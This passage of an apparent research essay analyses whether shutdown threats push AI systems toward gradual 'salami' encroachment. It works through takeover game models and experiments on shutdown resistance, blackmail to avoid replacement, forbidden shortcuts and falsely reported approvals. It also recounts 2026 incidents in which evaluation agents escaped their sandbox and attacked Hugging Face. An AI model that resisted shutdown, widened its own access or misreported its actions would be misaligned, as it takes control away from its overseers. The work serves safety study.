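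|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.980 | 1.982 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 100.1 | 10% |

The incentive comes almost entirely from the system's long horizon. A system with a discount factor of 0.5 hardly values anything beyond the next few periods, so a slightly longer life is worth almost nothing to it. The less a system stands to gain, the less risk it would accept. Keeping the password is worthwhile for a system with a discount factor of 0.99 if the chance that this leads to immediate shutdown is below about 5 per cent, but for a system with a discount factor of 0.5 the chance has to be below 0.1 per cent.

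In this model the system faces the same risk of shutdown however well it behaves. Such a risk cannot deter it because, as Schelling observed, a threat must give its target a way to avoid the punishment. The risk does give the system a reason to protect itself, and a larger risk gives it a stronger reason. Cutting the chance of shutdown by a tenth would raise the expected total by 5 per cent if that chance were 1 per cent per period, and by 10 per cent if it were 10 per cent.

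Now suppose that people shut down only systems that encroach, and never make mistakes. A system that stayed within its authority would face no risk of shutdown, so encroaching could not make it safer. Real shutdown policies would fall in between, since people raise false alarms and also retire well-behaved systems for commercial reasons. The threat of shutdown therefore pushes a system toward encroachment to the extent that good behaviour fails to protect it. A system might still want more computing power for its own purposes, but it would want that even if there were no threat.

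### Two models of all-out conflict

Salib and Goldstein model humans and misaligned AI systems (systems with goals people do not want them to have) as two players who each decide whether to attack. They chose the payoffs to illustrate the structure of the problem, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
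| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI gets more by attacking whatever humans do. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with further penalties would not help, because it already expects humans to try to shut it down or reprogram it and has nothing more to lose. They propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that peace becomes worth more to both sides.

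In this game, an attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side. Salib and Goldstein reason that anything less would provoke devastating retaliation. For example, an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from a much broader group of people.

Saklakov also considers only an all-out takeover. To seize control, the system gives up a one-time amount C of reward. It always succeeds, and then collects its reward forever with no risk of shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.99, an immediate takeover is worth 99 − C and cooperation is worth 50.3, so the system takes over if C is below about 48.7. If the chance of shutdown were 10 per cent per period, the system would take over if C were below about 90, because cooperation would be worth much less. Saklakov concludes that if the system would lose nothing by taking over, and people know this, there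 can be no stable peace, because people should shut it down first.

The results of these models change once the AI can also make small gains. Salib and Goldstein's payoffs give humans 5,000 for shutting down a peaceful AI and 3,000 for leaving it alone. Humans with those payoffs would never hesitate to shut the AI down, so it could not encroach safely. Suppose instead that humans depend on the AI enough to reduce their payoff for shutting it down from 5,000 to 2,000, and that they see what it does before they respond. They would leave a peaceful AI alone, but they would fight back against an attack, because they would get 1,000 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The AI would then get 1,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace, so the threat deters revolt.

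But the AI can get more than 3,000 by taking slices of 100 from the humans. After one slice it has 3,100 and they have 2,900, which is still more than the 2,000 they would get by shutting it down. It can take nine slices and finish with 3,900.

If each slice also deepens human dependence and makes shutdown worth 50 less to humans, the AI can go much further. Humans who look only at the present will tolerate 19 slices, which will leave them with 1,100 and the AI with 4,900, nearly as much as it would have gained from a successful attack. If the humans had foreseen this, they would have shut the AI down after the first slice and kept 1,950.

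The salami argument therefore requires that people lose by shutting down a peaceful AI, while the prisoner's dilemma requires that they gain. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games, including Chicken, might describe the relationship between people and AI. Saklakov's conclusion that people should strike first also assumes that they would rather lose the system than risk a takeover. That preference becomes less certain as people come to depend on the system.

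Small steps can also make a takeover less attractive in Saklakov's model. Suppose the system can take ten steps at the start, each of which cuts the remaining risk of shutdown by a tenth but carries a 1 per cent chance of immediate shutdown. Its expected total rises from 50 to about 67, so it would now give up at most 32 for a takeover instead of 49. If it had to give up nothing for a takeover, but a failed attempt led to shutdown, it would need a 68 per cent chance of success instead of 51 per cent.

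But small steps can also prepare for a takeover. Saklakov assumes that waiting never makes takeover easier, and notes that the analysis would be more complex if it did. Suppose a takeover's chance of success is 40 per cent before the ten steps and 80 per cent afterwards. At the start, a takeover is worth about 40 and cooperation 50, so the system holds back. After the steps, a takeover is worth 79 and cooperation 74, so the system attempts the takeover that the threat of shutdown had only delayed.

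### When power-seeking makes sense to an AI system

In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith describes the conditions an AI system must meet before it would seek power against its developers' wishes. It has to make plans, act on them consistently and consider unauthorized options. It must also care about the results of its actions over a long enough period to gain power and use it. A program with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to break into extra computers, even if they would help.

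Such a system then compares its best unauthorized option with its best permitted one. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how happy she is with her current life, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

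Carlsmith concentrates on large seizures of power, but *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* allows readers to substitute other forms of power-seeking for takeover. The employee might pad her expenses by $40 a month instead. For an AI system, the comparison might look like this:

| Factor | Open revolt | Small encroachment |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what the system gains | Very large | Small, unless it leads to more |
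| Chance of success | Low while people can still switch the system off | High |
| Dislike of the necessary acts | Strong, if training taught the system to avoid harm | Weak, because the acts resemble ordinary work |
| Result of failure | Shutdown | Often just a corrected permission |

The threat of shutdown mainly changes what an AI can expect if it revolts and fails. It does little to deter small encroachments, though an AI may not have much reason to attempt them either. An agent with no longer-term plan would find wider permissions useful only for completing its current task.

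Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that although power would help an agent achieve many possible goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity. He thinks many arguments about AI take this step too quickly. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

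This objection is weaker against small encroachments, since Thorstad grants that he may bend his scruples from time to time. But small violations don't necessarily build toward a large one. Someone can pad her expenses for thirty years without getting any closer to robbing a bank. If an AI system takes small steps to gain control, Thorstad's objection applies in full, and anyone making the argument still has to show that the system has that aim. If it only bends rules that get in its way, its gains may stay small.

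Training might also make a system unwilling to take small steps. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that safety will depend largely on AI systems rejecting unauthorized acts because they are unauthorized, whether or not the systems share people's long-term aims. A system that firmly refused to exceed its authority would refuse to keep the old password, just as it would refuse to stage a coup. But it can be unclear what counts as exceeding authority, much as it is unclear when Schelling's child is "in" the water. The agent that kept the password after the weekend's work might not have classed this as a violation.

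### Modest aims and short horizons

Many AI systems may want too little, or want it too soon, for salami tactics to help them. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes systems motivated mainly to perform well in training and evaluations. Current models already do things like writing a test's expected answers directly into their code. Many systems of this kind would be easy to satisfy, and many would care only about their current task. A system that cares only about its current task would have no use for a password it might need months later.

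A short horizon weakens both the deterrent effect of shutdown and the motive for slow encroachment. With a discount factor of 0.5, a system in Saklakov's model expects a total discounted reward of only about 2 from its entire future, so it would lose very little by being shut down. Redwood Research expects many fitness-seeking systems to misbehave noticeably, at least at first, because they cannot wait and care little about being caught later. This is nearly the opposite of salami tactics, which require patience.

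AI systems with modest aims can also make some encroachments. The billing agent widened its permissions because the job was failing that night, which required no long-term ambitions. Without such ambitions, there may be no strategy behind these steps, but the agent still ends up with the same permissions.

It's also uncertain whether modest aims would stay modest. In an analysis it presents as speculative, Redwood Research suggests that one running copy might start pursuing a long-term goal, perhaps because someone had given it an unusually ambitious task, and then spread that goal to other copies through shared memory. More capable systems might also take control just to guarantee the small thing they wanted. Some long-term goals may also come from the work itself. Carlsmith thinks most useful tasks are fairly short, but lists helping a company grow over the next five years as an exception.

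### Copies and successors

The United States wanted Florida through several presidencies, so an early seizure still served its goals years later. An AI company may run thousands of copies of a model and replace them all within a year, so a system that makes the first small encroachment may no longer be running to benefit from later ones.

This matters a good deal if the system places no value on its successor's future. Suppose the system with a discount factor of 0.99 also has a 10 per cent chance in each period of being replaced by a new model. Lowering its separate risk of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent then raises its expected total by about 0.8 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

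Copies running at the same time may not cooperate either. Redwood Research argues that a copy that cares only about its own reward would readily inform on another copy if doing so earned it reward. Carlsmith thinks copies of one model are more likely than different models to share long-term goals, but each copy might want power for itself, and people can monitor the messages between copies. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player. They argue that copies with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. That is true, but real copies might not meet those conditions.

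Small gains can still add up without a shared plan. Permissions stay with an account after the model that obtained them is gone, so if ten successive models each widened the billing account's permissions to get a job done, the eleventh would inherit them all. Carlsmith also expects models built with similar methods to have correlated faults, so many copies might take the same small step for the same reason without communicating.

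### Inspection and retraining

People can try to examine an AI system's mind, test thousands of copies of it in staged crises and then alter its intentions, none of which India can do with Pakistan's generals. They can also restore an earlier version, and they decide in advance what access the system gets, which Carlsmith calls "option control". This gives people far more opportunity for denial than a state has against its rivals.

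If retraining works, people have a useful response short of shutdown, contrary to the argument's premise. Suppose the company that would lose 100 by shutting down its agent could instead retrain it for 10, with a 70 per cent chance of regaining control. Retraining would be worth the cost once present and feared losses exceeded about 14, whereas shutdown would be worth it only once they exceeded 200.

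The threat of retraining may also deter a system that wants to keep its present goals, and Salib and Goldstein count retraining, like shutdown, as an attack on the AI. But if developers constantly retrain systems for ordinary commercial reasons, a system cannot avoid retraining by behaving well, so it has the same reason to protect itself as a system facing a constant risk of shutdown.

Developers still have to know when a system needs retraining. Thorstad, though sceptical of the larger argument, accepts that current systems are hard to interpret and that a system with unwanted goals might have reason to hide them. An inspection before release would also miss any goal that the system acquired afterwards in the way Redwood Research describes. Retraining changes the model but leaves its password, permissions and scripts in place.

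Shutdown also differs from nuclear retaliation in that a larger nuclear attack does more damage to its target, while a wider shutdown may not. Switching off every AI system instead of one would be much worse for people, but the one that misbehaved would be off either way. Unless AI systems care what happens to each other, threatening to shut down more of them makes the threat less credible and no more frightening.

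### Systems that threats cannot reach

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that deterrence would work at all against a highly capable AI that had escaped human control. They think such a system is unlikely to have the incentives that deterrence relies on. Economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might have little effect on it once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy.

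The objection describes a system that has already escaped, and *Preserving Security* offers reasoning about it but no evidence. Such a system would not need salami tactics, because the threat of shutdown would not deter it from larger actions. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that a system able to take over easily and by many different methods could ignore the consequences of failure and would probably find some method its training had not taught it to avoid.

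At the other extreme, people can switch off a weak system over any small breach without losing much. The salami argument therefore applies mainly to systems in between, which people can still shut down, but only by harming themselves. Salib and Goldstein also focus on a middle range of power, which they expect to be wide and to matter most in the short and medium term.

A system could move through this range by making small encroachments. In the drifting-threshold example, v falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as the agent's scripts and accounts multiply. If v reached zero, shutdown would achieve nothing, and the threat would have failed even though no one had defied it.

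### Losing control without an opponent

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to take it. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and competition puts pressure on any institution that keeps people in charge. Losing influence in one area can then make it harder for people to defend their influence in another, for instance when wealth that no longer depends on human labour shapes the laws.

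In this account, no AI system weighs the risk of shutdown against the value of another small step, so a more credible threat would change nothing. Most of the steps would not count as encroachments, because somebody authorized them. The billing company could reach the point where a shutdown would stop its invoices for weeks, even though the agent had never exceeded its authority.

Gradual disempowerment makes part of the salami argument more plausible, since it explains how shutdown could become ruinous without any scheming. It also makes the conclusion harder to verify, because a society that had lost control to patient AI systems might look much like one that had simply handed over its work. But salami tactics and ordinary delegation should respond differently to threats. A system using salami tactics should take fewer of the steps that people have begun to punish, and its encroachments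 should grow when the threshold for shutdown rises. Ordinary delegation should depend on price and convenience, regardless of the threshold.

### Whether small encroachments buy time

If the salami argument is right and the threat of shutdown has turned a likely revolt into a series of small breaches, most people would probably accept that trade. A revolt might be irreversible, whereas the company can cancel a stolen password the day it discovers the theft. Small breaches also leave a record, which can eventually justify a suspicion that no single breach would.

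The value of the extra time depends on what people do with it. If the company trained staff to run the billing by hand and listed every account that the agent uses, r might fall from 100 back to 20 and v might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Shutdown would then be worthwhile at losses of 22 instead of 200, so the agent would have much less room to encroach. If the company did nothing, the agent might use the same months to raise its chance of a successful takeover from 40 per cent to 80 per cent.

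The breaches might not alarm anyone enough to make them use the time. Redwood Research expects developers to notice fitness-seeking behaviour but thinks it may never be incriminating enough to make them stop and fix it. Small encroachments are especially easy to tolerate because each takes little effort to repair and has a plausible innocent explanation.

The optimistic reading also assumes that the system would have revolted without the threat. If it never would have, the threat did not delay a revolt. It may have made matters worse, if people shut down well-behaved systems often enough to give them a reason to protect themselves.

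## Experiments on AI models facing shutdown or penalties

Researchers can test parts of the salami argument by running the same AI model through the same scenario hundreds of times and changing only the threat. Most such experiments concern shutdown and a few concern fines and other penalties, but very few measure how large a violation is.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gave thirteen models maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

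Palisade then had the user tell the models to comply with shutdown, and resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the user said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter prompts raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction, so the two accounts may describe different conditions.

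Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models didn't know which instruction to follow, since the user had asked them both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) reports their similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
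|---|---|
| Shutdown notice arrives during the task, without warning | 7% |
| User warns the model in advance and tells it to comply | 84% |
| User adds that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| User also says that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown notice arrives after the task, without warning | 100% |

The 7 per cent is less serious than it looks, because this test counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save finished work. The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. The results don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the test was too sensitive to wording to reveal one.

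A commenter on their post objected that the model did have a reason to prevent shutdown, because shutdown would interrupt its task, and that clear instructions merely outweighed this reason. A reply accepted that the model had such a reason, but argued that people can control a goal they set in a prompt far more easily than one a model carries from task to task. The salami argument doesn't require a survival instinct, but a goal that ends when the list of problems is finished is too short-lived to motivate slow encroachment.

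Shutdown was also not a penalty in these tests, because every model that followed instructions was shut down and only disobedience could prevent it. The tests therefore show whether a model will protect its task from interruption, but not whether it would behave better to avoid being shut down.

Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, that Palisade studied a single task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

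### Models threatened with replacement

The AI company Anthropic tested 16 models in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025). In the best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 of 100 runs.

Anthropic also varied the models' reasons for acting. None of the 16 models blackmailed anyone when they faced no threat of replacement and no conflict between their goals and the company's. When they faced only the threat, most resorted to blackmail, even though the emails said the replacement had exactly the same goals. According to a passage quoted in the discussion under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, some models distrusted the claim about the replacement's goals, and some went straight to statements like "Self-preservation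 is critical". Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and doubt about whether the situation was real.

*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* argues that unclear instructions may explain some of the blackmail too. That explanation is less convincing here than in Palisade's test, because the blackmail continued when Anthropic put explicit safety warnings in the prompt.

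This is good evidence that a threat can change what a model does, at least in a fictional scenario, but poor evidence for salami tactics. Blackmailing an executive is a drastic act that almost any company would punish, and the model had one powerful piece of leverage and few smaller steps available. The threat was also unconditional, as in Palisade's test, so good behaviour would not have prevented the shutdown.

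Newer models may no longer respond this way. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage, with 48 runs in all. No model carried out the harmful act, although some answers to the blackmail scenario hit the length limit before the model finished refusing. If half the runs tested blackmail, 24 runs without it are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per cent. The models may also have recognised the scenarios, which Anthropic had published a year earlier. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public ones.

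### Newer models doing ordinary work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models routine computer jobs, such as finishing an analysis before the company retired the machine or keeping a service running on a small budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. Each of the seven jobs had eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

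The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17 per cent of their runs and accounted for two-thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did, but with 168 runs each, their true rates could be as high as about 2 per cent, which would matter for an agent that completes thousands of tasks.

| Change to the job | Change in the rate of shortcuts |
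|---|---|
| Official procedure no longer works | +15.7 percentage points |
| Rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Rules are vague | +4.8 points |
| Success becomes critical | 0.0 points |
| A critical job also becomes "existential" | −0.5 points |

The models' behavior changed a lot when they met an obstacle but hardly at all when the stakes were higher. In most of the cases the researchers traced, the model had tried the official procedure first. For example, when a budget fell 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 acted much like the billing agent that widened its own permissions because a job had failed overnight.

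Some of the models' final reports were also wrong. One described an unauthorized transfer as "finance-approved", though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such errors as proof of deliberate deception. Small, deniable violations therefore already occur without a threat of punishment. To show that a shutdown threat causes encroachment, an experiment would have to find more violations with the threat than without it.

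Other work from 2026 found much higher rates of shutdown resistance, but on behalf of other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in tests by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of another AI system in 99.7 per cent of trials if the two had worked well together before. A Google DeepMind team had found that models hardly ever schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goals, which companies' prompts seldom do. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. The teams studied different behaviour, so both may be right. If the Berkeley result holds outside the laboratory, it would weaken the view that copies of a model would readily inform on each other.

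*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a subtler test, in which a model judges whether a company should upgrade its software. The model is sometimes the system already in use and sometimes the candidate to replace it. Some models exaggerate the difficulty of switching when they face replacement and dismiss it when they are the candidate. Each recommendation might look reasonable by itself, so the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many of them.

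### Fines and other penalties

Experiments on penalties are closer to deterrence because the agent can avoid the penalty by obeying. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant for a simulated company. An environmental rule covered purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying cost the company an extra $2,400.

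Some versions mentioned no fine. The others described a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, a $4,800 fine with a "possible" one, or a $7,200 fine with a "likely" one. A company that cared only about money would break the rule under the $2,400 fine unless an audit were certain. It would obey under the $7,200 fine if the chance of an audit were above one in three. Some versions ordered the company to use certified suppliers, while others only mentioned that a regulation existed. Each model completed every combination 25 times. The table shows the percentage of compliant purchases for the models whose compliance fell most clearly.

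| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Mention, no fine | Mention, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |

These models were less obedient with a small fine than with no fine. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the larger drops are unlikely to be chance. Okamoto and colleagues compare the pattern to a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they took it as a price. When the rule was a command, Gemini 3 Flash returned to full compliance under the large fine. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash were much less sensitive and obeyed the command at every level of fine.

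Telling Grok that another company had paid a fine raised its compliance under the small fine from 8 to 92 per cent. This fits Schelling's view that a threat has to be credible, but it also shows how easily a sentence of context can change the result. An urgent deadline pushed every model's compliance to 9 per cent or below when the prompt mentioned only the regulation and a small fine.

The experiment cannot show whether a harsher penalty leads to smaller violations, because each purchase either obeyed the rule or broke it, with no partial violations. The fine and the chance of an audit also rose together, so their effects can't be separated. Finally, the company would have paid the fine, whereas a shutdown threat is aimed at the AI system itself.

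In 96 per cent of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the rule it was breaking, which would make the violation easier for people to see. Two of the four most compliant models, Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, had the highest shares of silent violations, in which the model didn't mention the rule, so these were not concentrated in the worst offenders. These figures combine many kinds of pressure, so they don't show whether fines made violations harder to see. However, penalties during training can teach a model to conceal misconduct instead of giving it up.

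Experiments in other settings have produced conflicting results on whether punishment works on AI agents at all. In a game described in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. When players could punish each other, humans contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round, while the AI agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less. The game measures the size of selfish acts, but the experiment used fairly small models, and the punishment came from other players instead of an authority.

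*PAVE* (2026) describes another experiment, in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that didn't. Agents built on GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while agents built on models trained for step-by-step reasoning joined the group without punishment and exploited it. *Law in Silico* (2025) found that simulated crime fell as the described punishment became more severe, but the model was playing human citizens. It may have learned how people expect criminals to respond to punishment without being deterred itself.

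### Thresholds and limited moves in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence that language models can recognise thresholds and choose moves that stay below them. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do, then chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

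The models talked about escalation ladders and treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold, although the prompts had not explained how to reason about either. They still crossed that threshold in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. A model chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases resulted from a game feature that sometimes made an action more extreme than the player intended. Claude threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64 per cent of its games but never chose all-out war, and described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

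Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the action was minor, but in the middle of the escalation ladder it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. An opponent who trusted its announcements because of its record on minor actions would have been badly prepared for larger ones.

One game resembled salami tactics from the defender's side. GPT-5.2 played both countries for 40 turns. Neither went beyond nuclear signalling, but one slowly lost territory. The losing side reasoned that fighting back might start an escalation that its opponent was more willing to endure. In Maass's terms, it accepted each loss because retaliation seemed too dangerous.

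GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline, often after a sudden large escalation. This fits the argument that slow encroachment requires patience, although Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

Threats rarely worked in these games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The 25 per cent figure means little without the rate at which opponents reduced force when nobody had made a nuclear move.

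The games show that models can reason about limited moves, as the salami argument requires, but not that a model would do so to protect itself. Each model was playing a national leader, some scenarios described a rising power that might not get another opportunity, and none of the models stood to lose anything.

### When a model recognises a test

In 33 per cent of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. The share rose to 89 per cent when the user had warned the model about the notice. One contributor to the discussion compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game might reasonably assume that this is another puzzle. Recognising a test may therefore have made the model look less obedient than it is.

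In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, recognising the test seems to have had the opposite effect. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. These statements do not prove what the model believed. But if a model breaks a rule 20 per cent of the time when it thinks a situation is real, never does so when it suspects a test, and recognises nine tests in ten, researchers will record a rate of only 2 per cent.

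More realistic tasks help keep models from suspecting a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it pointed towards the behaviour but had serious weaknesses. They found no strong grounds in any study to expect the same results outside the laboratory. They also warned that researchers may never be able to responsibly test the most dangerous behaviour under fully realistic conditions.

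Most of these experiments also last for only one short task, after which the model loses whatever it gained, whereas salami tactics might take months. Researchers can tell the model that a shutdown would stop payroll for weeks, but the model has no record of how the company behaved after earlier breaches. Cases of unsanctioned acts on real systems avoid some of these problems, but they rarely include a comparison condition.

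### An experiment on the size of violations

No published experiment appears to vary the severity of a sanction against an AI agent and then measure how large its violations are. Such an experiment would need three sanction regimes:

- **Rule alone.** The company forbids unauthorized access but mentions no penalty.
- **Graduated sanctions.** A small violation costs the agent some access, and a large one leads to retraining or shutdown.
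- **Shutdown only.** The company has no milder penalty, and its files make clear that switching the agent off would stop payroll for weeks.

The stated chance of detection should be the same in both regimes with penalties, and an agent that obeys should face no penalty. Each task should offer an honest route, a small violation, such as keeping an expired password, and a large one, such as taking control of another department's accounts. Researchers should rank the violations before they see any results.

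They should also count small violations per run, not as a share of all violations. The invented figures below show why.

| Outcome per 1,000 runs | Small violations | Large violations |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 60 | 40 |
| Shutdown only, if it deters large violations and changes nothing else | 60 | 5 |
| Shutdown only, if it also pushes agents toward small violations | 95 | 5 |

In the middle row, the share of violations that are small rises from 60 to 92 per cent, though the agents commit no more small violations than before. Only the last row supports the salami argument. Researchers would need about 900 runs in each regime to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 95 per 1,000 runs. They would need about 2,300 for a well-behaved model whose rate rose from 1 to 2 per cent.

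The researchers would also have to check whether the model believed the scenario. Asking during the task would suggest to the model that it was being tested, so they could ask afterwards, or have another copy of the model read the record and estimate the chance that the situation was real. Since a model's answer may be unreliable, they could also run some tasks with more obvious signs of a test. If violations became rarer as the signs became more obvious, they would probably be more common in real use than in the experiment.

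In a longer version, gains could carry over between tasks, so that an agent in the tenth task still had the password another copy had kept in the first. The researchers could then see whether small violations accumulated, and whether agents threatened only with shutdown gained more in total than agents facing milder but more believable penalties.

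## Incidents of 2026 and how developers and governments responded

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got into real computer systems, kept their access for days and left some of it for other agents. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how small violations add up than short experiments are, and they also show how people react. But nobody varied the threat the agents faced, so the incidents cannot show that a threat of shutdown caused the agents' behavior.

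The largest incident was in July, when about 700 agents run by OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of tasks named ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

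### Small steps before the break-in

The trouble began two months earlier. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

- 12 May: An agent that cannot find a file leaves a note asking other agents for it. Others soon begin to leave notes of their own.
- 26 May: Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity.
- 26 June: Agents gain administrator control of an internal service that supplies software to many experiments.
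- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. The staff on call trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that nobody needs to stop the run.
- 4–5 July: The agents use the service so heavily that it fails. OpenAI takes it offline and cancels their access.
- 7–8 July: Cyber evaluations resume, and within about a day agents are exchanging messages again.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face.

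This looks a lot like Schelling's child wading into the water, and it shows that a defender can let small losses stand simply because it doesn't see where they lead. The OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Ending one evaluation run in June would have done the company very little harm, so fear of a ruinous shutdown does not explain why it held back. In Maass's model, r was small, but OpenAI put x, the further losses it feared, close to zero. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

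No agent had to plan the sequence, either. Each was trying to finish its own task, and most of the agents that left notes in May had stopped running long before July. Their gains outlasted them in two ways. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available, which may have taught it to look for both. Then on 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator control. Maass treats salami tactics as a policy, so a sequence that nobody chose would not qualify, even though OpenAI lost control of the service a little at a time.

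### What the agents wanted

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI to investigate with the chief scientist of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators sampled 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and classified each agent's reason or reasons for joining.

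| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about, or access to, the program that would score their work | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

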